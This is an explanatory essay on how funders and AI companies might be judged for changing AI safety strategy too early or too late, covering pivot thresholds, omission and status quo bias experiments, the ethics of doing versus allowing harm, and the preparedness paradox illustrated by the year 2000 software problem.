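# Omission bias and hindsight in judging changes of AI safety strategy

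## What a strategy pivot is, and the two ways to mistime it

AI safety is the field of research, philanthropy and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from causing serious harm. Much of its planning depends on when AI able to transform the world will arrive, which nobody knows. Sometimes a funder, a research group or the head of an AI company comes to expect it earlier or later than before, and changes strategy to match. The change can come too early or too late. People who judge it afterwards have better evidence of the early mistakes, because cancelled programmes and failed predictions leave a record, whereas they mostly have to infer the losses from changing too late.

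Psychologists have described several biases that are relevant to such judgements, including omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than equal or greater harm from not acting. It is an open question whether these biases make people too lenient towards late changes of strategy, and stating that question precisely requires a few definitions and some arithmetic.

### Timelines and pivots

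People in the field call their beliefs about when transformative AI will arrive *timelines*. They often quote a single year, but a timeline is more useful as a set of probabilities by date, such as a 10% chance by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by 2035. It also matters which milestone the date refers to. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), complains that people who compare timelines often mean different things.

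AI timelines can shorten quickly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs that forecasting group, moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, three months after the group published its forecasting model. The group defines an automated coder as AI that an AI company would keep using to write software even if the alternative were to lay off all its human software engineers. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that human-level AI could be five to ten years away. By October 2026 he was saying two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

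The following month METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, concluded that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. Many people in AI safety shortened their timelines in response. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence and that many premises of the most alarmed forecasts remain in dispute.

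A *strategy pivot* is a deliberate shift of money, staff or public position from one plan for reducing AI risk to another. For example, a charitable funder might spend its whole AI safety budget on theoretical research that its staff expect to produce results in about ten years. After a season of news like the autumn of 2026, they consider moving the money to work that would produce results within two years. Different plans suit different arrival dates for AI. According to Forethought's research note *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, outreach to high-school students and support for junior politicians make most sense if AI takes another decade or two, while detailed plans built on existing techniques make most sense if it arrives very soon.

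The funder makes a *premature pivot* if it moves the money for a development that does not come in the period it planned for, and a *late pivot* if it moves the money only after much of the possible benefit is gone. Mowshowitz criticizes both mistakes, calling a plan bad if it assumes more time than 2027 allows and also if it stakes everything on 2027 with no fallback.

### Four outcomes

For simplicity, suppose that the funder either moves all the money now or leaves it where it is, and that powerful AI either arrives within three years or does not. That makes four outcomes. Ulrik Horn's *The Hidden Asymmetry in Personal Preparedness* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, lays out the same four for households deciding whether to act on early signs of a disaster. Applying them to a funder's strategy goes beyond the post.

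| | Powerful AI arrives within three years | It does not arrive |
|---|---|---|
| **Funder pivots now** | *Timely pivot.* Observers see near-term projects finished in time. They cannot easily tell how much worse things would have gone without them. | *Premature pivot.* Observers see cancelled grants, scattered research teams and a forecast that failed. |
| **Funder keeps the old plan** | *Late pivot, or none.* Observers see theoretical work overtaken by events. They do not see the projects that the money could have paid for. | *Justified wait.* Observers see the research programme carry on, and have no reason to remark on it. |

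Horn illustrates all four cells with a wildfire. If a family leaves early and the wind turns, it has paid for a hotel and lost a day's work, and the neighbours quietly think it overreacted. If the fire does come, the family has escaped on clear roads. A family that stays and smells only a little smoke feels that it chose well, but on another day, with almost identical warning signs, it gets stuck in traffic between burning verges. Horn argues that people's most common experience is "I waited and it was fine", so they learn to wait. Horn is 80 to 90% confident that this skew exists for many people, but bases this on the structure of the problem, some psychology and a handful of cases picked after a shallow search. The post makes no claim about how often early action is right.

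The table is older than Horn's post, and professional funders have used it. *Forecast-based financing* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2015) drew it up for aid agencies that receive flood and drought forecasts, and labelled the cells as hits, false alarms, misses and correct rejections. Its cases show that a miss can be easy to see. Forecasters had been warning of trouble in southern Somalia for eleven months when famine came in 2011, but donors had covered only 47% of the aid appeal during several months of urgent warnings. Within two months of the declaration of famine, they had given more than the full amount originally requested. In a false alarm in 1995, the Dutch authorities evacuated about 200,000 people from behind dykes that then held.

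One reader objected to Horn's version that early action can prevent the disaster, and success then looks exactly like a false alarm. The reader gave the example of the year 2000 problem. Companies and governments spent heavily to repair software that stored years as two digits, and little went wrong when the date changed. The objection is weaker for the invented funder if the columns stand for the arrival of powerful AI, whether or not harm follows, because one funder's grants will hardly change when it arrives. But the objection applies fully to anyone who pivots to campaigning for a pause in AI development. If the campaign works, AI arrives later, and the campaigners appear to have been wrong about the date.

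### The pivot threshold

How likely must short timelines be before the funder should move? Let *p* be its probability that powerful AI arrives within three years. Let *C* be what a needless early pivot costs, compared with having stayed put, and let *L* be what a late pivot loses, compared with having pivoted in time. A funder that pivots now is mistaken only if AI does not arrive, so its expected cost from error is (1 − *p*) × *C*. A funder that stays is mistaken only if AI does arrive, so its expected cost is *p* × *L*. Pivoting is the better bet when

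*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

Adding *p* × *C* to both sides gives *p* × (*C* + *L*) > *C*, and therefore

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

The right-hand side is the *pivot threshold*. If a premature pivot loses 1 unit and a late one loses 9, the threshold is 10%.

| Probability of short timelines | Expected cost of pivoting now | Expected cost of staying |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
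| 20% | 0.80 | 1.80 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 4.50 |

Doctors have had this rule for almost fifty years to help them decide whether to treat a patient who may not be ill. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, credit it to Pauker and Kassirer, and think that few clinicians use it because it requires a number for every harm. They suggest starting from the probability *p* and working out how many times worse acting too little would have to be than acting too much to justify acting. That ratio is (1 − *p*)/*p*, so at a probability of 20% it is four. For a patient with bacteria in her urine, no symptoms and a 6% chance of developing them, it is about sixteen. They doubt that leaving her untreated is sixteen times worse than giving her needless antibiotics, so they recommend watching and waiting. A funder that cannot put a number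 on either mistake can still ask, at a probability of 10%, whether being late would be nine times as bad as being early.

Some fields write the threshold as *C*/*L*, which is the same rule with *L* defined differently. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) gives the example of an animal that hears a noise and can either use 100 calories to flee or risk losing 10,000 to a lion attack. It should flee whenever the chance of a lion exceeds 100/10,000, or 1%. Fleeing uses 100 calories whether or not there is a lion, so the net loss from staying when there is one is 9,900, and 100/(100 + 9,900) is also 1%.

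Acting on a low threshold means often acting needlessly. If the animal flees at every noise that carries a 1% chance of a lion, 99 of its 100 flights will be needless, but Nesse still regards them as normal. Similarly, if a funder with a 10% threshold pivots at 10%, and its probabilities are accurate, the threat will not come in the period it planned for nine times in ten. At 20%, pivoting is clearly better, but the record still looks poor. If a hundred funders all pivot at 20%, eighty do so needlessly, for a total loss of 80 units. If they all keep their current strategy, twenty are unprepared when the threat comes, for a total loss of 180 units.

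Another of Horn's readers drew the opposite lesson from false alarms, that each one is evidence of a noisy signal and a good reason to wait. This is partly right, because the formula takes *p* as given, and a funder whose alarms keep proving false should lower its *p*, perhaps to below the threshold. But false alarms don't change the threshold, which depends only on the costs. The formula also leaves out the option to wait three months and look again. When good evidence is coming and a short delay loses little, waiting can be the best choice even for a funder already above its threshold.

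### Is a late pivot really the more expensive mistake?

The example assumes that *L* is larger than *C*. The disaster might be enormous, but that wouldn't guarantee the assumption is true, because *L* measures only the part of the disaster that this funder's pivot would have averted. The theoretical research the funder gave up might also have averted part of a disaster in a world where AI came later, so the size of the catastrophe affects both *L* and *C*. Which is larger depends on how much good the money does in each case.

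Forethought gives funders some reason to doubt that *L* exceeds *C*. In a note, it compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045, to see where effort matters most. People who already know the field and can work on the problem directly should probably concentrate on the early dates if their aim is to stop AI from taking over. For funders, Forethought leans towards dates nearer 2035. It is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in a couple of years, because that is too little time for new projects to grow or new researchers to train. If the invented funder is in that position, its late pivot loses little, but its premature pivot may lose a good deal, since some work meant for long timelines has to start now.

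The note tentatively puts the value of a future without AI takeover 30 to 50% higher if automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027, but concedes that its ranking of the dates might have been different on another day. Still, it is reason enough not to treat the 9 to 1 ratio as a fact. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold for pivoting is 50%. If a premature pivot is three times as harmful as a late one, the threshold is 75%.

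### Judging the decision and judging the result

A decision is good if it was reasonable given what the decision-maker knew, or could have found out, at the time, but its result also depends on luck. Suppose the funder's staff study the evidence, put the probability at 20%, and pivot, and three years later the AI they prepared for has not arrived. If pivoting too late is nine times as bad as pivoting too early, they decided well and got a bad result. A rival that pivoted on a rumour, without estimating the probability, would have decided badly even if AI had arrived the following spring.

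Results are some evidence of a decision's quality, but how much depends on what the decision-maker claimed. If the staff had announced a 95% chance, three quiet years would count heavily against their judgement. But they said 20%, so they thought three quiet years were 80% likely. A doctor or a weather forecaster can check such claims against hundreds of cases, but a funder may face a decision of this size only once or twice.

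We can test whether judges weigh the two mistakes by their real size by comparing the judges' thresholds with the threshold that the harms imply. Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2010), in *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis*, propose two questions for doctors: on a scale from 0 to 100, how much would you regret failing to give a treatment that the patient needed, and how much would you regret giving one that the patient did not need? A doctor who answers 60 and 30 thinks the omission is twice as bad, and so has a threshold of one in three. Someone who judges funders could answer the same questions about pivots. Suppose a needless pivot does 1 unit of harm and a missed pivot does 9, so that the right threshold is 10%. A judge who would regret both mistakes equally has a threshold of 50%, and will think a pivot at 30% reckless even though it was well above the right threshold.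 A judge whose threshold is too low could make the opposite error and condemn a funder for waiting at 5%.

The weights that judges give the two mistakes affect funders' decisions as well as the fairness of the verdict, because funders can foresee how they will be judged. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues include in the costs of acting on a forecast an extra cost for acting "in vain". This may include damage to the agency's reputation, which they note could outweigh the benefits of a worthwhile action. Part of that damage is a real cost, since an organisation that nobody believes can do less good next time. The rest is a penalty that the judges have chosen to impose. If blame adds 1 unit to the invented funder's cost of a premature pivot, the threshold at which it acts rises from 10% to 2/11, or about 18%. A funder that gives short timelines a 15% probability will then stay where it is, even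 though staying has an expected cost of 1.35 and pivoting, without the blame, has one of 0.85.

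## Omission bias, and whether keeping the old plan is an omission

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm from acting more harshly than harm from not acting. It could make a judge too harsh on premature pivots or too lenient on late ones. The difference in judgment counts as a bias only if the two cases are otherwise similar. If the person who acted also knew more or had worse intentions, the judge has a good reason to treat the cases differently.

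### Other reasons for staying put

People also stick with a plan for reasons other than omission bias. *Status quo bias* is a preference for the current state, whether or not keeping it takes effort. *Sunk-cost reasoning* means continuing because of money already spent, although no choice can recover it. *Loss aversion* means weighing a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. All of these usually favour the old plan, so seeing someone stick with it does not tell us why they did.

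Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission biases*, describe a case in which an omission changes the status quo and keeping it requires an act. Frank owns shares in Company B. His investment manager asks whether he would object to a switch into Company A. Frank says nothing, so the switch goes ahead, and he later learns that he would have been $1,200 better off with his old shares. Henry owns shares in Company A and gets the same question about moving to Company B. He objects, keeps his shares, and later learns that the switch would have made him $1,200.

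When the manager asks the question, omission bias favours silence and status quo bias favours objecting. Sunk-cost reasoning also favours objecting if the investor has already lost money on the old shares and wants to win it back. Loss aversion could favour objecting if he measures losses against the shares he holds now, or silence if he measures them against what will happen if he says nothing.

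Ritov and Baron asked 20 students to rank how bad the characters would feel in five stories of this kind. Fourteen thought that, in most of the stories, the person who acted to keep things as they were would feel worse than the person who let them change. Four thought the opposite. In a second experiment, 50 students chose between pairs of options such as loan schemes or insurance policies. The experimenters varied which option the students already had and which they would get by doing nothing. When a student's choice depended on which option required action, the student chose inaction 72% of the time. When it depended on which option was already in place, the student chose that option 51% of the time, about what chance would produce. Ritov and Baron concluded that at least part of what earlier researchers had called status quo bias was a preference for doing nothing.

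### What people choose, and how they judge others

In some experiments on omission bias, participants say what they would do, and in others they judge somebody else. DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban (2011), in *The omission strategy*, argue that researchers had wrongly treated these as the same, and that people choose omissions partly because of how others judge actions. The distinction matters here because this report is mainly about how people judge changes of strategy.

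In the best-known experiment on choice, Ritov and Baron (1990, *Reluctance to vaccinate*) told 53 students about a disease that kills 10 children in every 10,000, and a vaccine that prevents it completely but has side effects that kill some children. They asked the students for the highest death rate from the vaccine at which the government should still make it compulsory. Anyone who wanted the fewest deaths would have accepted 9 in 10,000. Only 9% of the students went that high, while 57% stopped between 1 and 8, and 23% would not accept any deaths. Raising the price of the vaccine fivefold made almost no difference, so cost does not explain their reluctance.

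The experimenters then changed one detail, saying that the vaccine would kill only children whom the disease would have killed anyway. Now 47% of the students accepted the maximum. Many of them had been troubled by the thought of killing a child who would otherwise have lived, even if the vaccine saved more children than it killed.

In the invented funder's case, a bias of this size would matter, but not always very much. A student who accepts at most five deaths from the vaccine to prevent ten from the disease treats a vaccine death as twice as bad as a disease death. Suppose a judge doubles the harm of a premature pivot in the same way. If a late pivot is really nine times as harmful as a premature one, the judge's threshold moves from 10% to about 18%, just as the extra unit of blame moved the funder's. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, it moves from 50% to 67%. In each case, the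 judge would wrongly criticise only the pivots made at probabilities between the two thresholds.

In another experiment in the same paper, students were even more reluctant to vaccinate when they learned that some children were especially vulnerable to the vaccine, although no test could identify those children and the overall risk was the same. Ritov and Baron think that people want to find out the missing fact before they act, even when they can't find it out. A funder has a good reason to wait three months for an informative report, but one that waits for certainty about timelines may, like these students, want information it has no way to get.

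*Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991) is the classic source on omission bias in judgements of other people. In the study, 57 students read about John, an amateur tennis player about to face a professional in a club final. John knows that his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in the restaurant's salad dressing. In one ending, John recommends the dressing, hoping to make him ill. In another, the opponent orders it himself and John says nothing, with the same hope. Of the 57 students, 37 (65%) consistently rated the silence as less immoral, and only one did the reverse. In a second story, a witness to a car accident either lies to the police or lets them blame the wrong driver. Here 39 students (68%) judged the silence less harshly, and none judged it more harshly. Among the students who drew a distinction, the average gap was about 28 points on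 a 100-point scale.

Most of the students who judged John's silence less harshly said that he had done less to cause the illness. Spranca and colleagues think this is a mistake, because John knew he could have prevented the illness by speaking. In a later experiment, about half of 27 students thought an act or omission was less immoral if the harm would have happened even without the person there. This could matter to funders, since powerful AI would presumably arrive even if a given funder had never existed.

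The bias is not universal, and it weakens when the experimenters make the person's intentions very clear. When they told a new group that John had been about to recommend the dressing but his opponent ordered it first, only a minority still thought that speaking would have been worse. People also seldom prefer the greater harm in order to avoid acting. In another experiment, 48 people rated the options for a patient with a 20% risk of brain damage if untreated and 15% if treated. They rated the more dangerous inaction higher in 13% of comparisons. When the experimenters swapped the risks, people rated the more dangerous treatment higher in 2%.

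These stories all involve sickness, accidents or deception, but DeScioli, Asao and Kurzban (2012), in *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains*, found the same pattern across a much wider range of offences. They gave 151 students pairs of stories about twelve offences, including theft, cheating in an exam, littering and burning a flag. In each pair, one person committed the offence by acting and another by failing to stop something. The students rated the omission as less wrong for eleven of the offences, and the difference for the twelfth, smoking marijuana, was too small to be sure of. For injuring someone, the average rating was 20 out of 100 for the action and 12 for the omission. The students would have sent the person who acted to prison for about seven months and the person who failed to act for about one.

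The gap appeared for all twelve offences when students judged the omissions first, but it disappeared for four of them when students judged the actions first. Perhaps people who have just condemned an action find it harder to excuse the matching omission. If so, someone who reviews a funder's premature pivots before its late ones might be stricter about the late ones than someone who starts with the late ones.

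Psychologists have since repeated one of the 1991 experiments in a preregistered study with 313 participants. Each participant read only one version of the story, and so could not compare action with inaction, but those who read about the harmful action still rated it as more immoral. The finding about judgement is therefore fairly solid, but it is much less certain how far it applies to funders. John wants his opponent to fall ill and knows how to cause this, whereas a funder that pivots late wants to prevent harm, is unsure when AI will arrive, and may never learn what its money could have achieved.

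### Where the bias disappears or reverses

The vaccine experiments have met serious criticism. In *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, Connolly and Reb (2003) asked 103 students and 192 other adults whether they would vaccinate, and a clear majority of each group said yes even when the vaccine was as risky as the disease. They argue that the questions used in earlier studies made people look more opposed to vaccination than they were. Participants seemed to choose whichever option they expected to regret less if it turned out badly, which led some to vaccinate and others to refuse. Few mentioned acting or not acting as a reason.

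The form of the question could plausibly matter this much. In *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, Lemli and Landy (2025) asked 500 people in three studies to compare cancer treatments that saved more lives with treatments that caused less suffering. Participants gave more weight to survival when they had to fill in a number that would make the treatments equally good than when they simply chose between them. The studies did not cover vaccines, so they don't show which of the earlier measures was at fault. But they give reason not to treat the highest risk somebody says they would accept as a precise guide to what that person would choose or condemn.

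There is also a good deal of evidence that people do not choose omissions for their own sake. Gärtner and Sandberg (2017), in *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?*, gave 400 people in Copenhagen a series of choices about real money. In the first, they could take 90 kroner and leave a stranger 10, or they could each get 70. For some participants, the computer had already ticked the selfish option. Half of these had to click a button to confirm it, while the others could just let a 40-second clock run out. If people prefer to be selfish passively, more of those who could wait should have taken the 90 kroner. Of that group, 47% did, compared with 44% of those who had to click, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

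The second experiment, with 453 people online, separated the effect of passivity from the effect of a default, the option offered as standard. With no default, 34% chose the selfish split. When the experimenters presented it as the existing payment, 58% confirmed it with a click. When people could also accept it by doing nothing, 56% accepted it. So the default had a large effect, while the experimenters detected no effect of passivity, although they could not rule out one of a few percentage points. In a third experiment, with a shorter time limit, passivity again had no clear effect.

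Gärtner and Sandberg point out that people might judge others' omissions more leniently even if they do not prefer omissions themselves. They mention the experiment in *The omission strategy*, in which people dividing money used a selfish passive option more often when a third party could punish them. That suggests people expect leniency for omissions. But the passive option was also the default, so people might have expected leniency for following a default, whether or not doing so required any action. A funder's old plan is nearly always a default, so judges may be lenient toward a funder that keeps it even if they are no more lenient toward omissions than toward actions.

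People sometimes show *action bias*, a preference for acting, or being seen to act, when waiting would do as well or better. The usual example is football goalkeepers, who dive to one side at more than 90% of penalties, though some psychologists have argued that they would save more by staying in the middle. A goalkeeper who stands still while the ball goes into the corner looks as if he did not try. The example is disputed, because the ball arrives too fast for a goalkeeper to see where it is going before he moves, and if more goalkeepers stood still, kickers would aim for the corners more often.

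Recent failure can have a similar effect. If a football team loses, and the coach fields the same players and loses again, people expect him to regret the second loss more than if he had changed the team. This fits an explanation that Ritov and Baron take from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller. People react more strongly to a bad outcome when they can easily imagine the normal course of events leading to a better one. Action usually stands out because doing nothing is normal, but after a defeat people expect a change, so inaction stands out instead.

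In *Reference points and omission bias*, Baron and Ritov consistently found that people thought worse of an act than of an omission when each led to the worse outcome. When each led to the better outcome, the difference shrank or reversed. A funder that pivots in time might therefore get extra credit for acting, which would partly make up for the extra blame it risks by pivoting too early.

### Does keeping the old plan look like an omission?

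The argument that omission bias protects late pivots can be put in three steps:

1. Judges blame people less for harm they allow by not acting than for equal harm they cause by acting.
2. A funder that keeps its old plan looks to judges as if it is not acting.
3. So judges blame a funder less for pivoting late than for doing equal harm by pivoting too early.

The experiments support the first step fairly well, at least for American students judging fairly simple wrongs. The second step is a claim about how organisations appear to the people who judge them, and none of these experiments tested it. Whether it is true depends on how the organisation runs.

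Suppose first that a funder has made five-year grants for theoretical research. In the third year, powerful AI begins to look much closer, and the funder lets the grants run. This is about as close to a pure omission as an organisation can get, because nobody has to sign anything and there may not even be a meeting where someone could propose a change. The second step holds here, and judges may be more lenient still if they assume that the funder never thought about moving the money. The omissions in the tennis story were all deliberate, but when an organisation does nothing, a judge often cannot tell whether it decided to or never considered the question.

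Keeping the old plan would look less like an omission if an adviser had urged the funder to pivot. In the story about shares, the students expected Frank, who silently accepted a change, to feel much worse than Paul, who thought about switching on his own and decided against it. Ritov and Baron suggest that being asked makes the rejected option feel closer. The students were predicting regret, and people may not assign blame in the same way. Still, a funder that received a written proposal to pivot will find it harder to say that the old plan simply continued.

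Suppose a funder makes one-year grants, and its board votes every December on whether to renew them. To keep the old plan, the funder has to vote, sign letters and send money, all on record. If nobody does anything, the grants lapse. Omission bias, strictly applied, would make judges harder on this funder for renewing the old grants than for letting them lapse, since it had to act to keep them going, just as Henry did with his shares.

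Annual renewal does not remove every excuse. A pivot stops some projects and starts others. The board's vote makes continuing to fund the old projects an act, but not funding new ones is still an omission. Renewal is also the default, and Gärtner and Sandberg's participants followed a default just as readily when they had to confirm it. Ritov and Baron recommend requiring people to act whichever option they choose, and expect this to reduce the pull of the status quo, but it did not obviously do so in their own experiment. When both options required a keystroke, students whose choice depended on which option was already in place favoured that option 62% of the time. A lenient verdict on this funder's late pivot would probably come more from a preference for the status quo than from omission bias.

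Finally, suppose a fund's founding document says it exists to respond quickly to progress in AI, and its donors gave money for that purpose. If it keeps its old plan while the evidence changes, it looks as if it isn't doing its job. Here the second step seems to fail, because the normal thing for this fund to do is to change course. After several months of alarming news, it is also in the position of the coach who has just lost, and judges may blame it more for keeping its plan than for making a change that proves needless.

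The evidence on people in such roles is mixed. Ritov and Baron report that people show the opposite of omission bias when a decision-maker holds a position of responsibility, but they base this on their own unpublished 1989 manuscript. In the tennis and accident stories, some students who refused to excuse the silence appealed to duty, and some who excused it said that warning the opponent was not John's job. When Spranca and colleagues asked people to decide about the risky treatment as a physician, as the patient and as a public health official, they found omission bias in all three roles. The average gap in favour of inaction was largest for the official, at 23 points compared with 11 for the physician, although the differences between roles could have been due to chance. An official is surely responsible for the public's health, so responsibility alone does not guarantee that people will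 favour action. It may matter more whether the role is specifically to act.

The second step fits the leaders of AI companies worst of all. A company that keeps its old strategy continues to train and release models, so the company itself causes much of the harm that a late change of course would fail to prevent. Judges who notice this have no omission to excuse. They might still see the existing release schedule as normal and a sudden halt as needing justification, but that would again be status quo bias.

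### Doing harm and allowing it

So far we have assumed that judges are wrong to treat equal harms differently. Many philosophers disagree because they think doing harm is worse than allowing it, as most people do when they say that killing is worse than letting die. If they are right, some leniency towards late pivots could be justified even where the second step holds.

Critics of the distinction between acts and omissions accept the practical part of the case for it. Spranca and colleagues note that people often fail to act because they do not know what will happen, that harmful actions usually take more effort and more ill will, and that people look after themselves better if they know that others may not help. These are reasons to be suspicious of harmful actions in general, but they are much weaker when the judge knows that two people had the same knowledge and intentions.

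A deeper defence of treating harmful acts as worse than omissions is that it protects people's freedom. Everyone can keep a strict duty not to harm others, largely by leaving them alone. An equally strict duty to prevent harm would never end, because there is always someone else to help, and it would leave people hardly any time or money for their own lives. Defenders add that each person's body and life are their own. If killing were no worse than letting die, a surgeon could justifiably kill one healthy patient to save five others with the organs, and the patient would have no special complaint.

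Critics doubt that there is a clear difference between acts and omissions. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett argued that the difference is only the number of ways in which someone could have moved. John has a few ways of getting his opponent to eat the dressing, but countless ways of not stopping him, such as looking out of the window or buttering his bread. Bennett saw no reason why that number should matter morally. Ritov and Baron argued from what the victims would want. Suppose someone must either kill five people or let ten die, and chance decides who the victims are. Everyone in the population is then twice as likely to die if the decision-maker does nothing, so everyone would prefer the decision-maker to act.

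Spranca and colleagues also object that philosophers who defend the distinction rely on intuitions about particular cases, which might be products of omission bias. The warning is fair, but a defender can reply that the critics also rely on an intuition, that only consequences count. The experiments cannot settle this disagreement. They show that a majority of students judged John's silence more leniently than his recommendation, and the experimenters call this a bias because they assume the two are morally equivalent.

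For funders, though, the dispute may matter less than it seems to. The argument from freedom applies to people who never agreed to help. It is a weak excuse for a lifeguard who watches a swimmer drown, because he took the job and other people on the beach may have stayed out of the water because they assumed he would go in. A fund that has promised to respond to AI progress is in a similar position. It chose the task, donors trusted it with money they could have given elsewhere, and other funders may have left the work to it. The practical argument about people looking after themselves also fails if they were counting on the fund.

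How much blame a funder deserves for changing course late depends on what it agreed to do. The foundation with five-year grants may have promised only to support good theoretical research. In that case it has some responsibility for reducing AI risk, but it has not agreed to watch the news and move its money every time timelines shorten. Critics could reasonably blame it less for being late than they would blame the rapid-response fund. That judgement would be about the foundation's role, and would hold even if doing harm and allowing harm were morally equivalent.

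A more basic problem with using the distinction to excuse late pivots is that pivoting too early and pivoting too late are both mostly cases of allowing harm. When a funder pivots too early, the main loss is the theoretical research it stops paying for, which might have protected people if AI had come later. The funder has stopped helping those people, just as a funder that pivots too late fails to help the people who needed protection sooner.

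The exception is the harm to people who relied on the old plan. A researcher who moved to another country for a five-year post has a real complaint if the funder withdraws the money after two, and so does a charity that turned down other donors. A funder that breaks its promises to them wrongs them, and a philosopher who takes the distinction seriously will give that wrong a lot of weight. But the funder can often avoid most of this harm by giving notice, honouring the contracts it has signed and directing only uncommitted money to the new plan.

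## Why the costs of a late pivot are hard to see

When a pivot ends a researcher's five-year post after two years, the researcher knows what happened and can complain. People harmed by a late pivot seldom can. Those it harms most are the people other projects would have protected, and they may never learn that those projects were possible. So even a judge who has no omission bias, and who cares equally about pivoting too early and too late, could underestimate the harm of a late pivot because so little of it is visible.

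### A loss with no name or date

Suppose powerful AI arrives in the second year, while the hypothetical funder is still paying for theoretical research. A reviewer can look up every grant the funder made, but the loss from the delay is counterfactual. It depends on what would have happened if the funder had moved the money in time. The reviewer has to estimate whether good short-term projects were available, whether they would have worked before powerful AI arrived, and whether anyone else would have funded them.

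If the reviewer gives each of these three a 50% chance, the money had a one in eight chance of making a difference. A second reviewer who gives each a 70% chance gets about one in three. Both sets of guesses are reasonable, but the second reviewer's estimate of the loss from the late pivot will be nearly three times the first's.

The loss from a late pivot is also spread across many people over a long time, with no closed project for a journalist to ask about. The people who would have done the short-term work took other jobs, and most never knew they might have had a grant. The losses from an early pivot are easier to find, because the funder may cancel a dozen grants on the same day and a journalist can call all twelve researchers.

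It is also impossible to name the day on which the funder became late, since each month of waiting does a little more damage. If a loss of 9 units builds up evenly over three years, each month adds a quarter of a unit. At any one monthly meeting, the loss from waiting another month looks smaller than the one unit that a needless pivot would lose, although the total loss from waiting is nine times that unit.

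### When preparation works

Suppose instead that the funder pivots in time. It pays for better security at AI companies, and thieves who would have stolen a dangerous model never try. The public sees powerful AI arrive without a disaster. Critics can still call the new projects unnecessary, even though the funder got the date right, and the next funder that listens to them will underestimate how much harm a late pivot would do. This is the *preparedness paradox*, in which preparation keeps the harm small and people conclude that the danger was small too.

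The usual example is the year 2000 problem, a disaster that software repairs may have prevented. The failures that occurred were mostly trivial. Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, mentions a shop that charged $91,250 in late fees for a video apparently borrowed in 1900. People disagree about whether the repairs explain why so little went wrong.

Quiggin (2005) argues in *The Y2K scare* that most of the money spent on preparing for the Y2K bug was wasted. By his account, Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion and the world as much as US$500 billion. His best evidence comes from places that did much less. Italy's official Y2K committee first met in February 1999, and later that year its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. The American and Australian governments planned to withdraw all but essential embassy staff from some unprepared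 countries. Yet European countries that had done little came through without evident trouble, and so did small businesses and schools that had not prepared.

Quiggin also thinks that governments could have known better in advance. Consultants had predicted that 35% of the failures would come during 1999, partly because many organisations started their 2000 financial year then. No critical system failures were reported that year, so he thinks the best forecast for 2000 was that there would be none. He was publicly sceptical before 2000, so he has a stake in this conclusion, but he also didn't need hindsight to reach it.

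The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* gives the opposing view. Software companies issued repairs worldwide, so countries and firms that did nothing benefited from others' work. Code reviews and practice exercises had also found faults that would have caused much more trouble if left unfixed.

Quiggin has two replies to the first point. First, according to the official warnings, engineers had to check vast numbers of individual devices, and Italy could not have done that by borrowing American work. Second, if countries could safely rely on other people's repairs, Australia should have done so too. The second reply is weak, because countries can rely on other people's repairs only as long as somebody else is making them.

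The first is stronger, and some of the people who did the work would partly agree with it. J. Greg Hanson, who led the US Air Force's $345 million programme, told CIO's *Was the Y2K Millennium Bug fear overblown?* that the problem mostly affected business software, because the clocks in many computer chips did not use calendar dates. According to Communications of the ACM, some hardware upgrades had been unnecessary, but serious disruption could have followed without the progress of the last six months. It is therefore likely that the repairs to business software were valuable and that much of the search for faulty devices was not.

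A more exact answer would have needed a proper evaluation, and according to Quiggin nobody carried one out. The Australian government's 17-page account of its programme did not compare costs with benefits. *Averting Disaster*, a post on the blog Quiet Babylon, remarks that a successful response and an overblown one look very much alike afterwards. Comparing countries that prepared with countries that did not is one of the few ways to tell them apart, but a funder whose work affects the whole world has no unprepared country to use for comparison.

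The paradox can also protect wasteful projects. Quiggin points out that people who recommended full repairs could always credit the repairs for a quiet New Year. A funder that pivots needlessly can likewise claim that its grants prevented a disaster that was never going to happen. An uneventful year is weak evidence either that the precautions worked or that they were unnecessary.

The Y2K case may also involve a late pivot. Programmers had talked about the bug since the 1980s, but politicians took little notice until the late 1990s, when, Quiggin says, it was too late to fix everything cheaply. Part of the cost of whichever repairs were worth making therefore came from starting late. The accounts record that part as spending on repairs, so it looks like a cost of acting.

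### "I waited and it was fine"

Horn's *The Hidden Asymmetry in Personal Preparedness* gives the 2009 H1N1 flu as one example of how people learn to wait. Some officials compared its early figures with those for the 1918 pandemic, but most people in rich countries read a few headlines, did nothing, and came to no harm. The few people who prepare early for a disaster that doesn't come strengthen the lesson for everyone else. For example, one manager of year 2000 repairs turned down a contract extension, organised local groups to prepare for the worst, and stored about six months' food for her family.

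Understanding the preparedness paradox does not stop people from learning through experience that inaction is safe. Horn notes that someone who believes programmers prevented a disaster in 2000 still remembers personally doing nothing and being fine. A small AI safety funder could easily learn the same lesson if it keeps its old plan while larger funders pay for the urgent work and all goes well.

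Horn is more confident in the skew itself than in his historical cases, and only 50 to 60% confident that they illustrate it clearly. One case is the 2011 tornado that killed about 160 people in Joplin, Missouri. Sirens sounded 17 minutes before the tornado touched down, but many residents waited for a clearer sign. Roughly three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms for the area warned. Horn takes no position on how much past false alarms contributed to the delay, because he considers the research on warning fatigue mixed.

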